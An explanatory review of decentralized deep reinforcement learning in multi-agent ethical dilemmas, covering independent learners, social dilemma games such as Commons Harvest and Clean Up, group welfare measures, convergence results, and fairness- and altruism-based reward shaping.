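# Decentralized deep reinforcement learning for multi-agent ethical dilemmas

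## Background: independent learners, ethical dilemmas and how outcomes are measured

Decentralized deep reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents that share an environment. Each agent learns by trial and error from its own experience, and no central controller chooses its actions. An ethical problem arises whenever the behavior that earns one agent the most reward harms or neglects the others. For example, agents that harvest a common resource can exhaust it, and an agent with plenty of resources can fail to share them with a helpless one that has none.

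Work on this problem draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which supplies the learning methods and most of the test environments, and on machine ethics, which studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that earlier reviews of machine ethics tended to leave out reinforcement learning because most of the relevant studies are recent. Decentralization is useful in practice because machines with different owners may have no common controller. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give the example of autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

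### Agents, returns and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an apple worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

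An imaginary orchard has a single patch of two apples. Agent A earns 1 for each apple and can eat one per step. An eaten apple grows back during the next step, but only if the other apple stays on the tree for that step. Once both are gone, the patch stays bare. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's return from eating both apples in a row is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If A is alone in the orchard, it does better by waiting a step after each apple, which gives a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, over a long episode.

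If agent B is added with the same rewards, it can take the remaining apple while A waits, and A then receives 1 instead of 1.9. The standard model for this situation is a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers the branch of the field in which all agents instead receive one joint reward. The conflict between A and B cannot arise there, because no agent can gain while another loses.

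Most of these games are also partially observable, meaning each agent sees only part of the state. Suppose A sees only the patch and the squares next to it. Its observation is then the same whether B is just out of view or at the far end of the orchard, but waiting is safe only if B is far away. Memory helps because A may have seen B approaching a moment earlier. Amato warns that a policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one using the whole history.

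### How the agents learn

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a Q-value for each action in each situation: the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step the method compares its old estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next situation, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

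Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation and α the learning rate. Suppose A's estimate for waiting beside one apple is 2, and α is 0.1. If the second apple grows back and the best action is then worth 3, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the estimate rises to 2.07. If B takes the apple and the patch becomes worthless, the target is 0 and the estimate falls to 1.8. A table can hold these estimates for the orchard, but not for a game that the agent sees as a picture. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore trained a neural network to compute Q-values from the pixels of Atari games. Their agent stored its past steps in a replay memory and learned from random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too similar to be good training data.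 It began by acting at random and gradually shifted to the action with the highest Q-value, with one action in ten still random at the end. Later versions, which François-Lavet and colleagues describe, compute the target with an older copy of the network, so that the target stays fixed for a while as the estimate changes.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. An actor network gives the probability of each action, and a critic predicts the return from the present situation. An action's advantage is its result minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 2 and A's waiting was worth 2.7, the advantage is 0.7. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed the method to keep these changes from overshooting.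 Their objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and gives no extra reward for pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If A used to wait half the time, one good batch of experience gives no reward for raising that above 60%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the version with this band averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. PPO has no replay memory. The agent gathers a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several passes over it, and then gathers a new batch.

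In independent learning, each agent runs its own copy of such an algorithm. A and B each have their own networks, experience and reward, and each treats the other as part of the environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach with one DQN per agent. Its appeal is simplicity, since any single-agent method can be used.

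Independent learning makes each agent's environment non-stationary, because the other agents change their behavior as they learn. While B is still wandering at random, waiting usually earns A a reward, and A's estimate of its value rises. Once B has learned where the patch is, the same action in the same situation earns nothing. Mathematicians have proved that, under mild conditions, tabular Q-learning reaches the correct values for a single agent in a fully observable environment. Amato writes that several independent Q-learners may never converge, and that the assumptions that would make them converge are still unknown. Replay memory adds another difficulty, because each agent trains on a different sample of the past. Some early multi-agent researchers switched it off and got better results.

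### What "decentralized" can refer to

An experiment can be decentralized in one respect and fully centralized in another, so at least four aspects need to be considered separately: the choice of actions, the training, the access to other agents' rewards, and the design of the ethical signal.

Execution is centralized if a single controller sees every agent's observations and picks every agent's action. This scales badly, since five agents with eight possible actions each already have 32,768 joint actions. When each agent acts on its own observations, execution is decentralized.

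Under centralized training with decentralized execution, agents share information while they learn but act alone afterwards. A common form gives each agent its own actor and trains the actors with a critic that takes all agents' observations and actions as input. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is legitimate because the critic is not used during execution.

The evidence that central training is an advantage is weaker than its popularity suggests. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that once the critics have converged, a central critic and separate critics push the actors in the same direction on average, but the central critic makes individual updates noisier. In their example game, two agents earn 11 if both choose a certain action, but −30 or 0 if only one of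 them does. Against a partner that picks among its three actions at random, that action is worth (11 − 30 + 0) / 3, or about −6.3, so both kinds of critic steer the agents away from it. The result undercuts the assumption that central training is what makes agents cooperate, but the proof covers agents with a joint reward and fully trained critics, so it does not settle what happens when agents' interests conflict.

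Parameter sharing, in which all agents use and update the same network, is a less visible kind of central training. Amato notes that the standard implementations of independent PPO, including those behind its best-known results, share parameters and so are not strictly decentralized. A method labeled "independent" in a paper's title may therefore still involve central training.

Many methods for making agents considerate add a social preference, a term in an agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. To compute it, the agent needs access to the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues object that these rewards are available in simulation but rarely outside it. Their own agents receive the others' observations and actions during training, but not their rewards.

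Last comes the ethical signal itself. It usually takes the form of an intrinsic reward, which expresses a preference or a moral principle, as opposed to the extrinsic reward that the task pays. In the simplest scheme the agent learns from

total reward = extrinsic reward + ethical weight × ethical reward

If A earns 1 for eating the last apple, and the ethical reward for stripping the patch is −1 with a weight of 2, the act yields −1 in total. Changing the reward is the most common approach. In the review by Vishwanath and colleagues, 22 papers altered the reward function and 8 altered the policy. Somebody has to write the ethical reward and choose its weight, and a researcher who gives every agent the same formula has made a central decision about morality, even if the agents then learn independently. The ethical reward can also come from human judgments or from sanctions by other agents.

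The experiments described below differ on all four points, so two systems that both carry the label "decentralized" may have little in common.

### Social dilemmas and other ethical situations

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The standard simple example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Leibo and colleagues use these payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a player that defects against a cooperator, and 0 for that cooperator. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

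A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome, as it is here, where each player gets 1 instead of 3.

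Leibo and colleagues define a two-player game as a social dilemma if mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited. The last of these holds here because 3 is more than the average of 4 and 0. Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it) or fear (mutual defection yields more than being exploited), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

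In a Markov game, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action. The orchard, for example, offers only moves such as walking, waiting and eating. To extend the definition of a social dilemma to these games, Leibo and colleagues sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measure of conduct, let the policies play each other, and check whether the average returns meet the same conditions. They call a game that meets them a sequential social dilemma. The orchard has the same tension. If A and B took turns eating one apple and letting it regrow, A would collect about 2.9 and B about 2.4, both more than the 1.9 that stripping the patch can yield. But if B is going to strip the patch anyway, A does better to strip it first. Self-interested independent learners often end up stripping the patch because their own rewards don't include the harm to others.

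Conflict between self-interest and the common good is only one kind of ethical situation, and in a way the easiest, since every agent stands to gain from the solution. Another kind is helping those who cannot help themselves. Suppose that B's picking arm is broken, and A can give B apples that A no longer needs. B can offer nothing in return, so giving does not serve A's long-run interest, and A's reason to give has to come from something other than the task's reward.

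In the remaining kind, moral values conflict with each other. Suppose B is hungry now and the patch has one apple left. Feeding B helps someone in need, but leaving the apple protects the orchard for everyone later. An agent with no interests of its own would still face this choice, and adding up the two values requires first deciding how much each one counts. In this literature, "ethical dilemma" covers all three kinds, in which an agent must trade its own goal against a moral demand or one moral demand against another.

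Published tests cover these kinds unevenly. Vishwanath and colleagues found that only one family of examples had become widely used, the fair sharing of resources among several agents. Others involved goals that conflict with values, such as a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong, or a game in which agents heading for a goal should put rubbish in a bin rather than throw it at one another. Research teams seldom used each other's tests, and they mostly compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. This makes it hard to tell which of two ethical methods is better, even when both outperform an agent without ethics.

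### Measuring how a group has done

The return measures how well a single agent has learned. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that no single number is adequate for a group with mixed interests, and they track several. Four measures matter most for comparing ethical agents.

Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses this name, while Perolat and colleagues call it efficiency. Both groups divide the sum by episode length, so raw figures from different papers are not always comparable.

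Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences between the returns of every ordered pair of agents, divided by the product of twice the number of agents and their total return. Equality is 1 when all agents have identical positive returns. The Gini coefficient remains in use, for example in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), which pairs it with the average resources per agent.

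The lowest return is what the worst-off agent gets. Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the returns, which for a fixed total is highest when all returns are equal and falls towards zero when any agent has nothing. A plain geometric mean drops to exactly zero in that case, however well the others do. Mohamed and colleagues soften this by adding 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtracting 1 afterwards. (They treat negative returns as zero, and in a game where losses are common they first add a constant to every return.)

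In a hypothetical example with two groups of four agents, each group collects 40 apples. In the equal group, every agent gets 10. In the unequal group, the agents get 25, 10, 5 and 0.

| Measure | Equal group | Unequal group |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 40 | 40 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare (with 1 added and subtracted) | 10 | 5.4 |

The six pairwise differences in the unequal group are 15, 20, 25, 5, 10 and 5. They sum to 80, or 160 when each pair counts in both directions, and 160 / (2 × 4 × 40) = 0.5. The group's Nash welfare is the fourth root of 26 × 11 × 6 × 1, minus 1.

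Collective return is the same for both groups, even though they divide it differently. The same problem appeared in an experiment by Mohamed and colleagues. The group of five agents with the highest total harvested 1,530 apples, about 300 per agent, but its poorest member earned nothing for the whole run, and the group's Nash welfare was only 70. Equality, in contrast, ignores how much the agents earn. Four agents with one apple each score a perfect 1, although they are all far poorer than the equal group in the table. Nash welfare accounts for both the total and its distribution, but it builds in a particular view of how much total output a fairer division is worth.

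Equality also depends on the period over which it is measured. If two agents take turns at a job that lowers the worker's own return, so that one earns 10 and the other 0 in each episode, equality is 0.5 within any episode but 1 over a long run. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before they compute any measure, so they count turn-taking as fair but not a fixed division into workers and beneficiaries.

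All four measures depend only on what the agents end up with, not how they got it, so ten stolen apples count the same as ten that an agent grew itself. This is a serious omission for agents with duty-based rewards, which penalize breaking a rule whatever the result. Researchers therefore also count particular acts. Leibo and colleagues, for example, recorded how often their agents fired a beam that removes a rival from the game.

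## Self-interested learners in Gathering, Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Leibo and colleagues counted how often agents used the beam in Gathering, one of three grid games that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018. In all three, agents move around a map, see only the area near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Their rewards take no account of how the others fare. Later researchers have tested many of their ethical methods on these games or close variants.

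### The rules and the ethical demands

Gathering has two players, who eat apples that reappear in the same place after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player that takes two hits drops out of the game for a set number of steps. A hit does not directly change either player's reward, so the only reason to fire is to keep the other player from eating apples while it is out. Since eating does no lasting damage here, acting ethically only requires leaving the other player alone.

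In Commons Harvest, regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby. In the version by Perolat and colleagues, an eaten apple has a 10% chance per step of growing back if there are five or more apples within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. A gap in a dense patch fills after about 10 steps on average, and a gap in a thinned-out patch after about 100. A bare patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Acting ethically means picking from dense patches and leaving the last apples alone, even though another agent may take them. This game also has a beam, and one hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

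Clean Up, which comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, has five agents, a field of apples and a river that waters the field. Waste appears in the river with a probability of 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level none grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. Agents clean with a beam that earns them nothing, and anyone in the field can eat the apples that result. Agents can fine a rival but not remove it, and a fine lowers the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1. The ethical demand in Clean Up is to do unpaid work for others, whereas in Commons Harvest an agent can avoid doing harm by standing still.

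### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues trained the two players as independent DQN learners for 40 million steps, with no ethical signal. They varied how long an apple took to reappear and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game.

Players fired more often when apples were scarcer or time-outs longer. Removing a rival gains nothing if apples return faster than one player can eat them, but when apples are scarce, the attacker has the whole supply to itself for as long as the rival is away. The differences appeared early in training, and where the rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose.

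When the team paired peaceful policies from the plentiful settings with aggressive ones from the harsh settings, most of the pairings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards, through a higher discount factor, were more aggressive. They tagged rivals more often, except where apples were very plentiful, because tagging takes time now and brings a benefit only later. Larger neural networks also led to more tagging, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents get more reward by catching their prey together. Larger networks led to more cooperation in that game because coordinating was the harder skill, so these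 results do not show a general link between ability and selfishness.

### How a group exhausted its commons

Perolat and colleagues used the same kind of learner in Commons Harvest. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method can produce restraint when restraint increases the agent's reward, but groups developed differently.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate the apples they came across and left plenty behind. They also stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring no benefit. Then they became good at finding dense patches of apples, and the apple stock collapsed. At the worst point, they stripped the map by about step 500 of each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

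After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to keep rivals away from scarce apples by tagging them, rather than to restrain their own eating. They tagged more and more often, even when apples were less scarce. Because this kept several agents out of the game at any moment, fewer were eating and the patches survived. When the experimenters disabled the tagging beam, groups frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode. In a sense, the group met the ethical demand of Commons Harvest by violating that of Gathering.

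The agents also fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium they all used it. Average returns would have been highest if seven of the agents had not used it.

### Why self-interested learning leads to defection

The grid games are too complicated to solve by hand, but the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the mechanism exactly. Let p be the probability that agent A cooperates and q the probability that B does. With the payoffs given earlier, A's expected payoff is

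3pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q

The terms in pq cancel, because 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. By symmetry, B's expected payoff is 1 − q + 3p, and the two payoffs sum to 2 + 2p + 2q.

Raising p therefore lowers A's own payoff by 1 per unit of p, whatever q is, while raising B's by 3 and the group's total by 2. A policy-gradient learner shifts its policy to raise its own expected payoff, so A lowers p, and B lowers q for the same reason.

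Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and each update lowers that probability by 0.1. Their payoffs start at 2 each, fall to 1.8 after one update, and reach 1 after five, when both always defect. At every update, an agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from the other's. Neither would have done better by keeping its probability fixed. If A had stayed at 0.5 while B moved to 0.4, A would have earned 1.7 instead of 1.8. Real networks learn from noisy samples and take steps of uneven size, but on average they move in the same direction, and a more efficient learning algorithm reaches mutual defection sooner.

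The derivation assumes a single round, in which A's choice cannot affect B's. If the agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened, an agent that defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. The derivation also assumes that each agent treats the other's policy as fixed while it learns. Independent learners do this, but some algorithms anticipate the other agents' learning.

### Four difficulties of learning without a controller

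Different rewards could turn the gradient around in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the grid games, four difficulties would remain even then.

One problem is non-stationarity, which Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) call the moving-target problem in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In Commons Harvest, heading for the densest patch was a good policy while the other agents were still wandering. Once all the agents had learned it, they emptied the map and earned less, even though they had become more skilled. Technical settings can also affect how often agents attack each other. When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the replay memory in Gathering from 100,000 steps to a million, the players attacked less. Their explanation is that more experience of the rival helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps a player aim it.

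Another difficulty is working out which actions led to a reward. An agent that cleans the river in Clean Up gets no immediate reward. The apples grow later, in another part of the map, and other agents may well eat them. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple that appears 100 steps later is worth 0.37 now, and if all five agents are equally likely to eat it, the cleaner's expected share is about 0.07. An apple within reach is worth almost 1. The number of apples also depends on what the other four agents do, so the effect of one agent's cleaning is hard to detect, and it can even be zero. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of these games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that apples grew in their Clean Up only if at least three agents cleaned, so an agent that tries cleaning alone learns that it is useless.

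Rewarding every agent for every apple removes the conflict of interest but makes this problem worse. An agent is then rewarded for apples it had nothing to do with, and it can score well while contributing nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In Clean Up, the PPO agents of Guo and colleagues scored 0 with individual rewards and 970 with a common reward. They scored 1,780 when another agent's apple counted half as much as an agent's own, probably because each agent could again tell which rewards it had caused. In a Harvest map without walls, though, the common reward did best, with 420 against 67 for individual rewards. (In the main training curves of *SocialJax*, even the selfish agents share parameters.) Larger groups make credit harder to assign. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) cites a proof that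 the probability of an update in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

The games can also have several equilibria, and nothing in independent learning favors the good ones. Guo and colleagues mixed restrained and greedy policies in Harvest and found that an agent did better by showing restraint if everyone else did, but better by being greedy if some of the others were. This is more hopeful than the prediction of economic theory, that taking another apple from a commons usually benefits the agent that takes it, whatever the others do. If those are the only two policies available, universal restraint and universal greed are both stable. Learners that begin by competing for apples are likely to end up with universal greed. In the map without walls, a single greedy agent did severe damage by taking the last apple from patch after patch. When walls divided the apples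 between two rooms, severe damage required more than one greedy agent, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

Chance can decide who benefits from the equilibrium a group reaches. Perolat and colleagues ran a version of Commons Harvest in which only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent used it to guard a small territory, kept the territory well stocked, and earned more than the other eleven, which stripped the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams, the first agent to learn to keep the others out of a walled area took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one walled area was more fertile than the rest, the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

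Agents with identical interests can also run into this problem. Two agents could divide a square orchard into northern and southern halves or into eastern and western ones. Either division works, but if one agent takes the northern half and the other takes the eastern half, they get in each other's way in the northeast quarter and neglect the southwest. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that most analyses of optimal joint policies assume there is only one, and that coordinating without communication or rules fixed in advance is still hard.

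The last difficulty is deciding who takes the less rewarding role. Clean Up needs some cleaners, but once there are enough, any other agent gets more reward by harvesting. If two of five agents have to clean, there are ten possible pairs. All ten may be equally good for the group, but each is bad for a different two agents. Independent learners cannot agree on a pair beforehand or promise to take turns. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, purely self-interested agents failed in Clean Up. In the groups that succeeded, which used a modified reward, two of the five agents consistently did most of the cleaning. In the 2026 tests by Mohamed and colleagues, plain PPO still fell behind agents with social preferences, but the most productive groups often left one member with almost nothing, as in the earlier harvesting example.

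### Does independent PPO converge?

For a single agent, the theory behind PPO guarantees that small enough updates never make the policy worse. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* that this guarantee does not carry over to independent PPO, because it assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent updates. Limiting each agent's change separately is not enough. If four agents each make an action 20% more probable, which the usual band allows, their joint action becomes 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as probable. Sun and colleagues restored the guarantee by limiting the combined change of all the agents, which in practice means giving each agent a narrower band in larger groups. Somebody then has to set the band for the whole group, and the proof covers only agents that share a reward. *Decentralized Policy Optimization*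 (2022) offers a modified algorithm that guarantees improvement and convergence with decentralized training, but again only for cooperative tasks.

Independent PPO has worked well in practice when agents are on the same side, despite the lack of a guarantee. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that it matched or beat the leading centralized training methods on a popular set of team combat tasks. They suggest that it may be robust to some forms of non-stationarity.

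When agents' interests conflict, the known convergence results concern simpler relatives of PPO, and they are mixed. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* that agents that start close enough to a Nash equilibrium will converge to it with high probability if the equilibrium meets a stability condition. Their proof covers games small enough for a table of states and actions, so it does not extend to deep networks. Without such a condition, agents that start near an equilibrium may not reach it. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) describes a fairly simple class of control problems in which this can happen, with some agents cycling indefinitely.

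No algorithm is likely to solve the general problem quickly. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) studied agents that see only their own feedback and cannot communicate. They sought an equilibrium weaker than Nash's, in which the agents' policies may be correlated and no agent gains by committing in advance to a different policy. They proved, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that no algorithm can accurately approximate this equilibrium in polynomial time for every such game. They also gave an algorithm, different from PPO, that appears to be the first for these agents to work in all such games in less than exponential time.

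The strongest positive results are for Markov potential games, in which there is a single function, common to all agents, that changes by the same amount as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that independent policy-gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in these games. The class includes tasks with a shared reward, but it also includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the function is −p − q if p and q are the two players' probabilities of cooperating. Independent learners are therefore guaranteed to converge to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it is the only equilibrium.

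## Agents rewarded for fairness or altruism

Changing the agents' rewards can stop mutual defection from being the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The most direct way to change them is to give each agent a social preference, such as concern for the other's payoff or a dislike of unequal shares.

### A weight on the other agent's payoff

The simplest social preference adds the other agent's reward to the agent's own, multiplied by a weight w:

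prosocial reward = own reward + w × other's reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's expected payoff was 1 − p + 3q and B's was 1 − q + 3p, where p and q are their probabilities of cooperating. A's prosocial reward is therefore

(1 − p + 3q) + w(1 − q + 3p) = 1 + w + (3w − 1)p + (3 − w)q

Cooperating still lowers A's own payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3, but A's reward now includes B's payoff multiplied by w. A therefore gains from cooperating only if 3w exceeds 1, so it must weight B's payoff more than a third as much as its own. With w = 0.2, the factor in front of p is −0.4, and A still learns to defect, but more slowly. With w = 0.5, the factor is +0.5. If both agents have this weight and start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, each update with the same step size as before raises both probabilities by 0.05. After ten updates, both agents always cooperate and each receives a payoff of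 3.

The factor 3w − 1 does not contain q, so A cooperates whatever B does. That makes A easy to exploit. If A has a weight of 0.5 and B is selfish, A learns to cooperate and B learns to defect, so A earns 0 and B earns 4. A's prosocial reward is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Defecting would yield only 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so A keeps cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that rational agents will exploit an unconditional cooperator, and that a robust agent stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is not cooperating. A fixed weight cannot produce that response in a one-round game.

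Some games do not punish a lone altruist in this way. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied a game in which two players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who forages always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets less than 1. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria, but selfish learners often settle on foraging because it is safe. The researchers proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting points from which learning leads to joint hunting. The prosocial player can also gain, because its partner earns more by joining the hunt than by foraging. With five players, the effect depended on who played with whom. One prosocial agent at the center of a star-shaped network could change the outcome, but in a fully connected group even many prosocial agents sometimes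 had little effect.

Peysakhovich and Lerer write the reward as (1 − c) × own + c × other's, so the threshold w = 1/3 corresponds to c = 0.25. They warn against values of c near 1. At c = 0.9, an agent would give up 8 points to get its partner 1 point. At c = 0.5 or below, it gives up reward only if the two agents' total rises.

No formula gives the threshold in a Markov game, but it can be measured. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven PPO agents without shared parameters, first on their own rewards alone. Each agent then kept a shrinking share of its reward and split the rest equally among the other six. In Commons Harvest, the group's total was 208 when agents kept 46%, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, another agent's apple is worth about 0.4 times as much to an agent as its own. Clean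 Up required a weight of about 0.5, the same value that did well in the test by Guo and colleagues described earlier.

These thresholds are for agents that already have selfish habits. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, a somewhat smaller weight on others was enough, though learning took longer. Agents that shared rewards could still divide the work unevenly. In one recorded Clean Up group, an agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples. Its share of the others' rewards made this worthwhile, but its return would be zero if only the apples it ate were counted.

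### Preferences about the distribution

A prosocial reward rises whenever the other agent earns more, no matter how much that agent already has. Two other common preferences depend on how the rewards are distributed.

Social value orientation comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

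angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

own reward − weight × |target angle − actual angle|

Only the ratio affects the angle, so one apple each and a hundred apples each both give 45°. Mohamed and colleagues instead add a term proportional to cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × others' average outcome. With φ = 90°, that term keeps growing as the others' average outcome rises, whereas the version by McKee and colleagues penalizes any departure from a particular ratio.

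Inequity aversion comes from a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. It has separate penalties for being behind and for being ahead:

u = r − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

Here r is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and e and eⱼ measure how well the agent and another agent j are doing. The sums run over the other agents. α weights the amounts by which others are ahead, and β weights the amounts by which the agent is ahead.

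In a one-round game, e is simply the payoff. In a longer game, agents earn rewards at different moments, and comparing them step by step would be misleading. If A eats an apple now and B eats one at the next step, A is ahead by 1 and then behind by 1, although they have earned the same. Researchers therefore use a running sum that slowly forgets:

new e = γλ × old e + new reward

The product of the discount factor γ and a second factor λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If it is 0.975, A's sum is 0.975 and B's is 1 just after B's apple, so they are almost equal. An apple from 100 steps ago counts for only 0.08. The same smoothing applies to reward angles.

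In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion has a different effect from a prosocial weight. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the other gets 0. With β = 0.5, this lead of 4 reduces the defector's reward by 2, leaving it with 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Any β above 0.25 makes cooperation the better reply to cooperation. Against a defector, though, cooperating yields 0 or less and defecting yields 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as in the hunting game. An agent with this preference has no incentive to let a defector exploit it, but if two such agents begin by defecting, neither gains by switching alone.

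### Guilt in Clean Up and envy in Commons Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties in groups of five agents. Each agent trained with an actor-critic method older than PPO and could see every player's running sum at every step. They searched over possible weights and got the best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They loosely call aversion to being ahead "guilt" and aversion to being behind "envy."

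The guilt penalty has a small weight but applies at every step. An agent that is 10 apples ahead of all the others loses 0.5 per step for as long as the gap lasts. In Clean Up, the fastest way to shrink the gap is to clean the river, because that makes apples grow for the others to eat. Groups in which all five agents had the guilt penalty earned far more than selfish groups. Envy did not help in this game. An envious agent can fine the others, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

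The results in Commons Harvest were the opposite. Giving all five agents the guilt penalty helped only slightly. Agents need to leave apples unpicked, but whether this narrows a gap depends on where the apples and the other agents are, so the penalty is a noisy training signal. Envy in just one of the five agents was enough for a sustainable harvest, because it gave that agent a motive to punish. If a single rival is 10 apples ahead, an α of 5 reduces the envious agent's reward by 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 per step. Fining the rival reduces the envious agent's reward by 1 and the rival's by 50, which wipes out the rival's lead. Agents that strip the patches get ahead first and therefore attract the fines, so restraint becomes the better policy even for selfish agents.

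The fines that maintained this order destroyed so much reward that the group's collective return fell far short of the number of apples it ate.

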